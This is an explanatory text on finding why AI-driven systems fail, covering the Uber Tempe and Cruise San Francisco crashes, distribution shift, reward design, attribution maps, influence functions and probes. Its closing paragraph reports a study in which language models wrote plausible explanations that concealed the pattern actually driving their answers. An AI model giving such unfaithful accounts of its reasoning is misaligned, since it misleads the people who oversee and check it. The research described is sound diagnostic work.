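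Small tests can make a system look more reliable than it is. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth had six models repair faulty code and checked each repair by rerunning the system. The three models that used step-by-step reasoning each fixed all five faults, while the three that didn't fixed one each. A model that fixes five out of five could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation used for the 68 clean router installations.

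An agent that is right about a third of the time can still save engineers work if they can test its suggestions on a copy of the system, where a wrong one wastes a few minutes. Applying a wrong suggestion directly to a live system is dangerous. Knight's engineers did this with their own theory when they removed the new code from seven working servers.

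## Separating a learned component's mistake from the rules around it

After engineers find the component that gave a wrong output, they still have to work out how the rest of the system turned that output into harm. If a camera model labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, the effect depends on the software that receives the label, much of which people may have written as rules. The records of two crashes, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, are detailed enough to distinguish many of the software's misjudgements from the rules that acted on them.

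### The chain from sensor to brake

An automated driving system traditionally works in six stages, each using the output of earlier ones.

| Stage | What it does | Usually learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings | No |
| Classification | Labels each object, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian | Yes |
| Tracking | Links sightings of the same object over time, which gives its speed and direction | Sometimes, but often written equations |
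| Prediction | Estimates where each object will go next | Often in newer systems |
| Planning | Chooses a path and a speed | Partly, usually within written limits |
| Control | Turns the path into steering and braking | Rarely |

The last column describes common practice, not any particular vehicle.

Later parts of the system can reduce an error or make it worse. If the planner brakes for anything in the car's path, mislabelling a pedestrian as a bicycle makes no difference. But if the planner uses a rule that bicycles keep to their lane, the wrong label changes the predicted path, and the car may not brake.

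### Tempe: the changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's logs.

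| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
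| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The wrong labels did so much damage because of the rules in the prediction stage. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It had no goal for unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

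Each change of label therefore erased the evidence that she was walking across the road. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved 5.6 metres sideways between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, which is more than the width of a lane (about 4 metres). A continuous track would have shown that movement even when the label changed.

Keeping the history might still not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had stayed the same just long enough to give the software a short history, yet the software still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The assumption about lanes may have outweighed a few tenths of a second of sideways movement. Only a rerun with the history kept could show whether it would also have outweighed a longer record.

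### The one-second delay

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards, it could brake up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

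Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason. This was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB's list does not show how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

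We can use the recorded speeds to estimate what each rule contributed. When the delay began, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact.

| Rules removed | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph (recorded) |
| The delay | A little under 39 mph, with the alarm a second earlier |
| The delay and the ban on braking only to soften a crash | 35 mph |
| Those two and the limit on how quickly braking could build up | 17 mph |
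| Those three and the cap on braking force | The SUV stops after 21 metres |

These figures are rough because they leave out brake lag and the chance that Herzberg would have walked clear of a slower vehicle. A lag of a tenth of a second would use up the margin in the last row.

The delay fails the but-for test if it alone is removed, because the software would still not have braked hard. Removing only the ban on softening a crash would have made almost no difference either, because the delay left only 0.2 seconds. An investigator who removed one rule at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

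### What else could have prevented the Tempe crash

With an earlier prediction, the emergency rules would not have mattered. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 74 metres away. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a little over half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it in about 50 metres, or somewhat more if the braking built up gradually.

With a steady and correct label, the software might have predicted that Herzberg would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as their label stayed the same. The NTSB says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian partly because its design did not allow for jaywalking. The wrong label may therefore have come partly from a design assumption about where pedestrians walk.

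Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Even if the claim is correct, it cannot show which change made the difference, because Uber revised several things at once, including how the software combined data from its sensors and whether it kept an object's history.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Even so, Uber's disabling of the braking probably passes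 the but-for test.

The operator's inattention probably passes the test too. She was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the SUV was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in its test vehicles, and that person might have noticed Herzberg or the phone.

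### San Francisco: a frontal impact treated as a side impact

The fullest account of the second crash is in a filing by Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company then owned mainly by General Motors. In the filing, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviews what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent provides a technical analysis. Cruise commissioned Exponent's analysis, and Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and General Motors. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted.

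On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph. It stopped 1.8 seconds later with the woman underneath, but after less than a tenth of a second it drove on, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

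After a collision, the software used the object's last tracked position to estimate which side of the car had been hit, and chose a response based on that estimate. The woman was lying in front of the car, but the lidar sensors that the system relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and chose to pull over. It would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact.

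The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule allowed it to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop.

The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have looked for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. A check on the vehicle's state had ended the dragging, although the software still had no record of a person underneath. The side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them.

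| Factor | Kind | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hit the pedestrian | Human driving | The Cruise car does not hit her |
| The software did not anticipate that she could end up in its lane | Prediction or planning | The Cruise car might stop in time |
| The software registered a side impact | Tracking and collision detection | Emergency stop, no dragging |
| The car could drive on after a side impact with a person | Written rule | No dragging |
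| The map had the lane edge wrong | Data | Probably no dragging |
| The label "pedestrian" came and went | Classification, probably learned | Dragging still likely, according to Exponent |

Exponent's reason for the last row is that the collision rules treated every object as they would a pedestrian, unless it was a motor vehicle or other large object, so the exact label made no difference to the response. This rules out a direct effect, but the label may have mattered indirectly. Exponent also says that intermittent classification and tracking left the software unable to track the object accurately, which led to the wrong response. Because Cruise redacted much of the description of its perception software, outside engineers cannot check whether the label had this indirect effect or tell how much of the tracking was learned.

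For the crash in the second row, Exponent concludes that the Cruise car might not have avoided the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Yet Exponent also calculates that braking would have prevented contact if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before that point, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. Few human drivers would have managed that, since Exponent puts the usual response to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. A computer can respond much faster if its designers have prepared it for a pedestrian thrown from another lane. Cruise's software had predicted paths on which the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide, but it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path.

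### What Cruise told regulators

According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company began briefing officials on the morning of 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but not to point out the dragging unprompted. For one meeting, it prepared the statement "We have not identified a fault in AV response".

| Audience | What they received on 3 October | What followed |
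|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that cut out before the car moved again, and the full video that afternoon | Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a written report on 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | In dispute | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees | No dispute mentioned |
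| Journalists | A clip that ended at the impact, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |

The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees interviewed said they had played the full version despite connection problems, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it likely that Cruise had played the full video but that the regulators could not see the dragging. It did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings depends mainly on one side's recollections and notes.

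NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first written report left out the dragging. Its second, a week later, left it out again and stated that there were no updates. A paralegal wrote both, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed the second. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had deliberately misled regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Interviewees also told the firm that one employee had expressed relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

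Because of the omission, an engineer who saw only the press clip would have studied a collision that a human driver had started, and would have had no reason to examine the rules for what the car did next. Investigators should therefore ask for the whole recording, up to the vehicle's final stop, and a written description of every movement it made.

### Did the AI fail?

If "AI" means the whole driving system, it failed in both cities, but an engineer can't tell from that which part to repair. If "AI" means only the learned components, the claim that it failed is partly true of Tempe and has little support in San Francisco.

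In the Tempe crash, the SUV's classifier labelled Herzberg wrongly from the first detection until the impact. The classifier was very probably learned, as most are. KPBS (2019) reported that the SUV had not recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The failure to recognise her fits a learned misjudgement, but the braking design concerns rules that people wrote.

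Investigators with a working copy of the software could separate the model's mistake from the effect of the rule with two reruns. In the first, they would keep the original rules but supply the label "pedestrian" throughout. In the second, they would keep the recorded labels but stop the software from discarding the history. If each change alone made the SUV brake in time, both the wrong labels and the rule would pass the but-for test. Assigning 60% of the harm to the model and 40% to the rule would then make no sense, because both were necessary for the crash.

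Changing the rule may still be better than retraining the classifier. A retrained classifier could recognise people with bicycles and still switch between labels for someone pushing a shopping trolley. Keeping an object's history helps whenever its label keeps changing. Uber made this change after the crash, and also allowed its software to brake hard to soften a collision.

In San Francisco, the dragging resulted from a wrong position estimate, a rule that relied on that estimate, and a map error. A learned component may have contributed to the wrong estimate, but the published analysis doesn't establish that. A rule that kept the car still after any contact with a person would have prevented the dragging even with the same wrong estimate, as long as the software treated the hidden object as a possible person, which Cruise's rules already did.

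Each rule had a purpose, so blaming only the rules would also be too simple. A car that stops in traffic after every light contact can cause another collision, and discarding an object's history makes sense if a new label means that the software had confused two objects. The designers' mistake was to let the rules depend so heavily on labels and positions that could be wrong. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily overestimate how obvious this mistake was beforehand. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) lists this bias among the limits of accident studies.

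In the formal finding on Tempe that Appicharla quotes, the NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the model or the rules. Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision were among the contributing factors. The board reasoned that everyone should expect an experimental system to make mistakes, so safety depended on the protections around it. That reasoning would not apply directly to the Cruise car, which had nobody behind the wheel.

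### When one network replaces the chain

Both investigations relied on records of what one part of the software had passed to the next. Some newer vehicles produce fewer such records because they use an end-to-end design, in which developers train a single neural network to turn camera pictures and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve were among the developers using this approach in 2025 and 2026.

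If such a vehicle had hit Herzberg, its log might have contained the pictures and the chosen path but no list of labels. An investigator could not have told from that log whether the network had failed to detect her, had detected her but predicted that she would stop, or had predicted her path correctly but still planned a path that did not avoid her. In the older design these are separate errors in classification, prediction and planning, and each has a different remedy. The two reruns described above would also be impossible, because there would be no label to replace and no separate rule to change.

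The term "end-to-end" can mislead, so an investigator should ask where the network begins and ends. Exponent calls Cruise's prediction model "end-to-end", but other software tracked the objects before the model received them, and a separate planner received its predictions. Engineers could still inspect the model's inputs and outputs.

Some end-to-end networks also produce a list of detected objects, for example to show on a screen. The network may calculate this list separately from the path, so the list doesn't necessarily restore the old boundary between perception and planning. A pedestrian could then appear on the screen without having affected the path. If the network does use the list to plan, engineers can delete the pedestrian from it and see whether the path changes.

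Without such a list, engineers can edit the input. For a crash like the one in Tempe, they might remove the bicycle from the recorded pictures and run the network again. If the vehicle now brakes, the bicycle mattered. They can then put the bicycle back and move the pedestrian to a crosswalk. Each edit tests one suspicion, but it may also leave unnatural edges or shadows that the network responds to. Engineers should therefore make control edits too, such as removing a bush the same size as the bicycle.

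If a separate object detector finds the pedestrian in the same pictures, then the pictures contained enough information to detect her, but this does not show whether the driving network used that information.

One argument for end-to-end designs is that, in both crashes, much of the harm arose where one component passed information to another. A single network has no written rule that discards an object's history when its label changes, and it might have learned from examples that people pushing bicycles cross roads. But it could also have learned something equally harmful that nobody would find by reading the code.

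Developers can keep part of the old boundary by placing a simpler, separate safety system around the network. An emergency brake with its own sensor and log could stop the vehicle when the network makes a mistake. After a crash, the log would show whether something was in the way and when the brake system detected it. Developers would have to decide in advance which system controls the brakes when their commands conflict, the problem that led Uber to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

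## Finding out why a model gave a wrong output

When a replay with the recorded input and weights gives the same wrong output, engineers know which model to examine but not what to change. More training examples help if the training data lacked such cases, but not if the sensors could not have shown the difference. Four questions separate the main possibilities. Engineers mostly need the training data to answer the first two, and usually need experiments to answer the others. The table uses an invented example in which a camera model misses a stop sign.

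| Question | What might have happened | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Was the input unlike the training data? | Snow covered half the sign, and no training picture showed that | Add such pictures and retrain |
| Was a label or the objective wrong? | Annotators had left many stop signs unmarked | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Did the model rely on a misleading cue? | It had learned to look for the white line on the road, which had worn away | Add signs without lines |
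| Could the input have settled the question? | A parked van hid the sign | Add a map or another sensor, or drive more cautiously |

Several answers can be yes at once, so engineers should not stop at the first.

### Was the input unlike the training data?

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe three ways it arises. The training data may have left out some conditions, it may have come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or cases that were rare in training may have become common. This change in frequency matters because training usually minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while making many mistakes on rare cases.

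The right answer for a familiar input can also change. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues call this concept shift in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025). Ten cars at a red light may be the last of rush hour on one evening and the first of a concert crowd on another. Comparing inputs won't reveal this shift, because the ten cars look the same.

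When the inputs themselves have changed, engineers can measure by how much. Traffic engineers compare two hourly flows, *A* and *B*, with the GEH statistic:

GEH = √(2(*A* − *B*)² / (*A* + *B*))

Traffic engineers usually treat a value below 5 on the GEH statistic, which compares two traffic flows, as a good match. Flows of 100 and 160 vehicles an hour give 5.3, while 1,000 and 1,060 give 1.9, so the same difference of 60 vehicles produces a higher value on a quiet road. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, adapted the statistic to count how many five-minute intervals differ substantially between two traffic patterns. They trained a signal controller on each of 20 simulated patterns and tested it on all 20, which gave 400 results. They did the same with a conventional controller that responds to road sensors.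 Travel times rose with the distance between the training and test patterns for both controllers, but distance predicted the learned controller's results better.

A large distance still does not prove that the shift caused the failure. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues took a controller trained for one traffic pattern and tried it on four others. On one with heavier traffic, the average trip took 245 seconds, compared with 147 under a controller retrained for that pattern. On another, the average was 83 seconds with the original controller and 85 with the retrained one. Engineers can look for stronger evidence by testing inputs between a familiar case and the failing one, to see whether errors begin where the training data ends.

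Some systems include a detector that warns of unfamiliar inputs, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the input was familiar. The National Academies point out that a network learns to represent only what its training task required. A model trained to tell cars from trucks may ignore what is on the roof, so it could represent a car with a ladder sticking out in front the same way as any other car.

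### Was a label or the objective wrong?

To check the labels, engineers can take the training examples most similar to the failing input and have a second person label them without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels often disagree, the model may have learned the error from its training labels.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns without labels, by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Its designers give it a numerical reward for good results. If they choose the reward badly, harmful behaviour can score well, and more training will reinforce it. Suppose a traffic signal's controller loses one point per second for each waiting vehicle. It loses 300 points if it leaves a single car on a side street for five minutes, but 400 if it lets the car out by holding 20 cars on the main road for 20 seconds, so it leaves the car waiting.

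Traffic experts using *MARLens* (2024), a tool for inspecting such controllers, found a similar problem in a simulation, where vehicles were stuck at a junction whose controller attended to only one stream of traffic. One expert recommended adding each vehicle's waiting time to the reward or limiting how long a signal could stay in one phase.

### Could the input have settled the question?

If two situations need different outputs but give the model the same input, training cannot make it right in both. Engineers can therefore ask what other situations would have produced the same input. They can also compare the model with a hand-written program that uses the same sensors. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic signals, makes this comparison at a junction with failing sensors. It includes MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that favours movements with long queues behind the signal and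 short ones beyond it, and a fixed timetable that ignores the sensors.

| Sensor failure rate | Learned controller | MaxPressure | Fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 s | 273 s | 198 s |
| 20% | 169 s | 269 s | 198 s |
| 50% | 236 s | 401 s | 198 s |
| 70% | 425 s | 504 s | 198 s |

The figures are average travel times. Between the first row and the last, they rose by 253 seconds under the learned controller and by 231 seconds under the hand-written rule. Most of the increase probably came from the missing data, though an engineer who saw only the learned controller's results might have blamed its training. The remedy would be to switch to the timetable when many sensors fail.

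### Changing the input and running the model again

Engineers can find a misleading cue most directly by editing the input and running the model again. For a crash like the one in Tempe, they might remove the bicycle from the pictures. They can also change a quantity gradually, for example by darkening a picture in 20 steps, to find the point where the model starts to fail.

Two cues can mask each other, like the two faults in the traffic-light example. If snow and pine trees can each make a model mistake a dog for a bear, the mistake remains when only one is removed, so engineers have to remove both. An edit may also create an input that could never occur, such as a road full of moving cars with an average speed of zero. Engineers can learn little about the model's behaviour in service from its output on such an input.

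Automated searches can try many more changes than a person can. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program varies simulated encounters between aircraft to find the most likely encounters that end in a near miss. Engineers can then study the near misses it finds. Finding none does not guarantee safety, because the search cannot cover every encounter.

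### Looking for groups of similar errors

A group of similar wrong outputs points to a gap in what the model learned, while a single one may be a fluke. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2% of people overall but six of the 50 who are pushing bicycles at night. At the overall rate, it would miss about one person in a group of 50, and it would miss six or more in only about one of every 2,000 such groups. The bicycles or the darkness are therefore probably contributing to the errors.

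But software can easily search 2,000 groups, such as people with umbrellas at dusk or people near buses, and on average about one of them would look this bad even if the errors were random. Engineers should therefore collect new pictures of the suspicious group and test the model on those.

The search can also miss real groups, because it depends on how the software measures similarity. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu and co-authors tested their search program on 1,235 cases where they already knew which group a model handled badly. It correctly identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier programs.

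### Feature-attribution maps

A feature-attribution map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. On a picture, high scores usually appear as bright patches. One kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel or number changed slightly. SHAP, another common method, adds each input to various combinations of the others and averages its effect on the output.

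A gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes in the input. If a model already gives "pedestrian" the maximum score, slightly altering the pedestrian's outline may not change that score, and the map will mark the outline as unimportant.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, used gradients to explain a small route adviser. The adviser steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, using six numbers that include the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Near the zone, those coordinates had the highest gradient-based scores, and the researchers concluded that the adviser was taking safety into account. But the zone never moved, so the two coordinates never changed, and the adviser could have learned to fly a fixed curve around the middle of the simulated area. Moving the zone and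 checking whether the aircraft's path moves too would show whether the adviser uses the coordinates to avoid it, but the paper does not report this test.

Some saliency maps barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. Adebayo and co-authors, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This should greatly change any map that explains what the network learned. Simple gradient maps changed greatly, but maps made with guided backpropagation stayed much the same. Those maps had looked convincing because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

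Even a faithful map cannot show what is missing from the input. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) simulated a junction where a learned model controlled the signal, and blocked one lane beyond the sensors' range. A queue built up where the sensors could not detect it. SHAP attributed the model's choice to the light traffic near the stop line, and nothing in the explanation looked wrong.

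Gozlan and Goldman's own method simulates what would happen over the next 15 seconds under different signal choices. Ten seconds after the blockage began, it recommended overriding the model. They present this as an advantage over SHAP, but they report no matching run without the blockage, so the recommendation may have had another cause. In real use, the simulator would also need the blocked lane as an input, and if someone had already reported the blockage, the operator would have little need for the method to find it.

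### Tracing an output to training examples

Engineers who suspect the training data would like to know which examples led to the wrong output. They could remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but a million examples would need a million retrainings. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of *z* on *z′* = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *z′* is the case under investigation. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from a given answer. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied item by item and the results added. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying a training example's gradient by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, estimates how far the weights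 would move without that example.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on *z′* would rise if *z* were removed from the training set. A positive value means *z* moved the model towards the answer given for *z′*, and a negative value means *z* moved it away.

In an invented example, a model predicts every delay as the average of four past delays: 10, 10, 10 and 30 minutes. The 30 is a typing error. The model predicts 15 for a new case where the right answer is 10, so the loss, which is half the squared error, is 12.5. In this model *H* is 1, and each gradient is the prediction minus the recorded delay. For the typing error, the formula gives (15 − 10) × (15 − 30) / 4 = −18.75.

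| Example removed | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after recalculating the average |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 10s | +6.25 | +9.72 |
| The 30 | −18.75 | −12.5 |

The formula correctly identifies the harmful example but gets the amounts wrong. It predicts that the loss will fall below zero, which is impossible. It assumes that each removal is a very small change, but here each one removes a quarter of the data. That assumption is more reasonable with thousands of examples.

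Large networks cause other problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and *H* is too big to calculate exactly, so programs approximate it. Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same data can therefore produce different models, which standard tracing methods ignore. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), whether such a method gives valid results also depends on how the developers trained the model.

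Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small language models. They trained one model on text that included sentences with a certain grammar pattern or in support of a certain fact, and another on the same text without any such sentences they could find. For the test questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence were of the kind they had removed.

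| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten that matched, best result |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

For "himself" and "herself", an ordinary keyword search did much better and found matching sentences every time. Some of the other sentences may still have been relevant despite the low scores, since "the boy hurt his knee" could also teach a model which pronoun to use. For facts, though, most of one method's top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. An engineer who deleted the ten highest-ranked examples might well leave the source of an error in place.

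Tracing works better for finding wrong labels. A training example's self-influence measures how strongly the model's output for that example depends on having trained on it. Mislabelled examples tend to score high, probably because nothing else in the data supports their labels. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) found self-influence effective for detecting mislabelled examples, but none of the measures it tested could detect anomalous ones. For images, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traced errors to specific regions of individual training images and found misleading patches that ordinary attribution maps had missed.

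### Reading and editing a model's internal numbers

A network calculates many numbers between its input and its output. Engineers can train a second, simple model, called a probe, to tell from the numbers at one point in the network whether, for example, a pedestrian is present. If the probe correctly detects a pedestrian in a picture for which the network failed to brake, the information reached that point, though the network may not have used it. The probe could also have learned its own cue, so engineers should test it on new pictures.

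They can test whether the network uses the information by editing its internal numbers. One way is to run the network on a picture it handles correctly, copy some of the internal numbers from that run into the failed run, and let the calculation continue. If the output becomes correct, the difference between the two runs passed through those numbers. As with edited pictures, the resulting mix of numbers may be one the network would never produce by itself.

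Such an experiment does not necessarily show where to make a repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and co-authors used this kind of copying to locate facts in language models, then edited weights to change those facts. The layers where they had located the facts were not reliably the best ones to edit.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

A method for explaining a model's outputs can pass technical tests and still fail to help an engineer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and co-authors planted known faults in image models. Attribution maps could show that a model relied on the background, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. When people were given the maps to decide whether a model was defective, they mostly ignored them and judged by whether the model's answers were right.

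In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and co-authors tested a harder and more realistic case, in which the user does not know what misleading cue to look for. Attribution maps, tests for named concepts and rankings of training examples were all ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur. Some maps also pointed to a planted cue when the model did not use it.

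Later work gives little reason to expect better maps alone to solve this. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that maps failed to help people when the important regions looked alike across categories, however faithful the maps were. A map that highlights a dog's ear shows that the ear affected the output, but not which feature of the ear mattered. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence from user studies mixed. Explanations sometimes stop people from relying too much on a model. Researchers more often score explanations by computer than test them on people.

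Extra detail in an explanation can even do harm. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment on explanations of a model that discriminated by race or gender. Adding information that was correct but didn't help people judge the model's accuracy or fairness increased unjustified support for the model. A long report full of accurate charts could mislead an investigator in the same way. It is safer to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input.

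### A signal controller that held up ambulances

In *SignalClaw*, Lei, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a failure that illustrates the order of the questions. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control 16 junctions in a traffic simulator. Vehicles waited about eight seconds on average in ordinary traffic. The researchers then added an ambulance every five minutes.

| Controller | Average delay, all vehicles | Average delay, ambulances |
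|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 48.5 s | 385.2 s |
| MaxPressure | 14.2 s | 42.3 s |
| Learned network | 11.3 s | 78.5 s |
| MaxPressure with an ambulance detector and a priority rule | 14.8 s | 0.8 s |

The network was not trained on any examples with ambulances, but adding them to the simulator and retraining would not be enough, because the network also needs a new input. It receives only totals for each direction, such as the number of vehicles and the length of the queue. These totals would be the same if an ordinary van replaced the ambulance, so the network has no way to give one priority over the other.

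The other methods would have helped less. An attribution map could only have ranked the network's inputs, none of which identified an ambulance. Tracing would probably have found training moments that had similar queues but no errors.

Lei and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the missing examples and the missing input. These gaps explain why ambulances got no priority, but not why they waited seven times as long as the average vehicle. A controller that cannot tell ambulances from other vehicles should delay both equally on the same route. The timetable, which was not trained, also held ambulances about eight times as long as the average vehicle. The ambulances' routes may have been longer or crossed more busy junctions. Sending ordinary cars along the same routes would test this.

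The table also suggests a simpler repair than replacing the network. Adding the detector and the priority rule to MaxPressure cut the ambulances' delay to under a second and slowed the average vehicle by only 0.6 seconds, or 2.1 seconds with ambulances every two minutes. The same rule might work equally well when added to the learned network, but Lei and colleagues did not try this.

### What changes for trading models

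A trading model's forecasts are often wrong even when nothing is faulty. Suppose a model normally predicts the direction of a price correctly 52% of the time, and an engineer suspects that it has dropped to 50%, no better than chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the engineer needs about 3,900 independent forecasts. At one a day, that takes more than 15 years. A model that forecasts every minute produces that many in ten trading days, but neighbouring forecasts depend on each other, so the engineer needs more than ten days of them. Engineers therefore learn more from a group of large losses or a sudden change in the model's inputs than from one bad forecast.

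The market also reacts to the model. If a fund trains a model on data from years when the fund traded little, and then trades heavily on the forecasts, its orders move the prices the model is meant to predict. Competitors may notice the pattern and trade ahead of it. This is a distribution shift that the model helped cause, and retraining on recent prices may not fix it, because trading on the new model's forecasts will change the market again.

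A firm can test whether its own trades make its forecasts less accurate by comparing forecasts for securities in which it was a large share of the day's trading with forecasts for those in which it was a small share. But the firm often places large orders on its most promising forecasts, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A better test is to pick some forecasts at random and not trade on them. If those are more accurate than the rest, the firm's trading is probably part of the problem.

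Changing one input at a time is less informative for markets, because prices, volumes and the gap between buying and selling prices move together. Doubling only the volume may produce a combination of inputs that has never occurred. Engineers can instead replace all the inputs with those from another day.

### What changes for language models

A language model can explain its own answer, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model reached the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and co-authors gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

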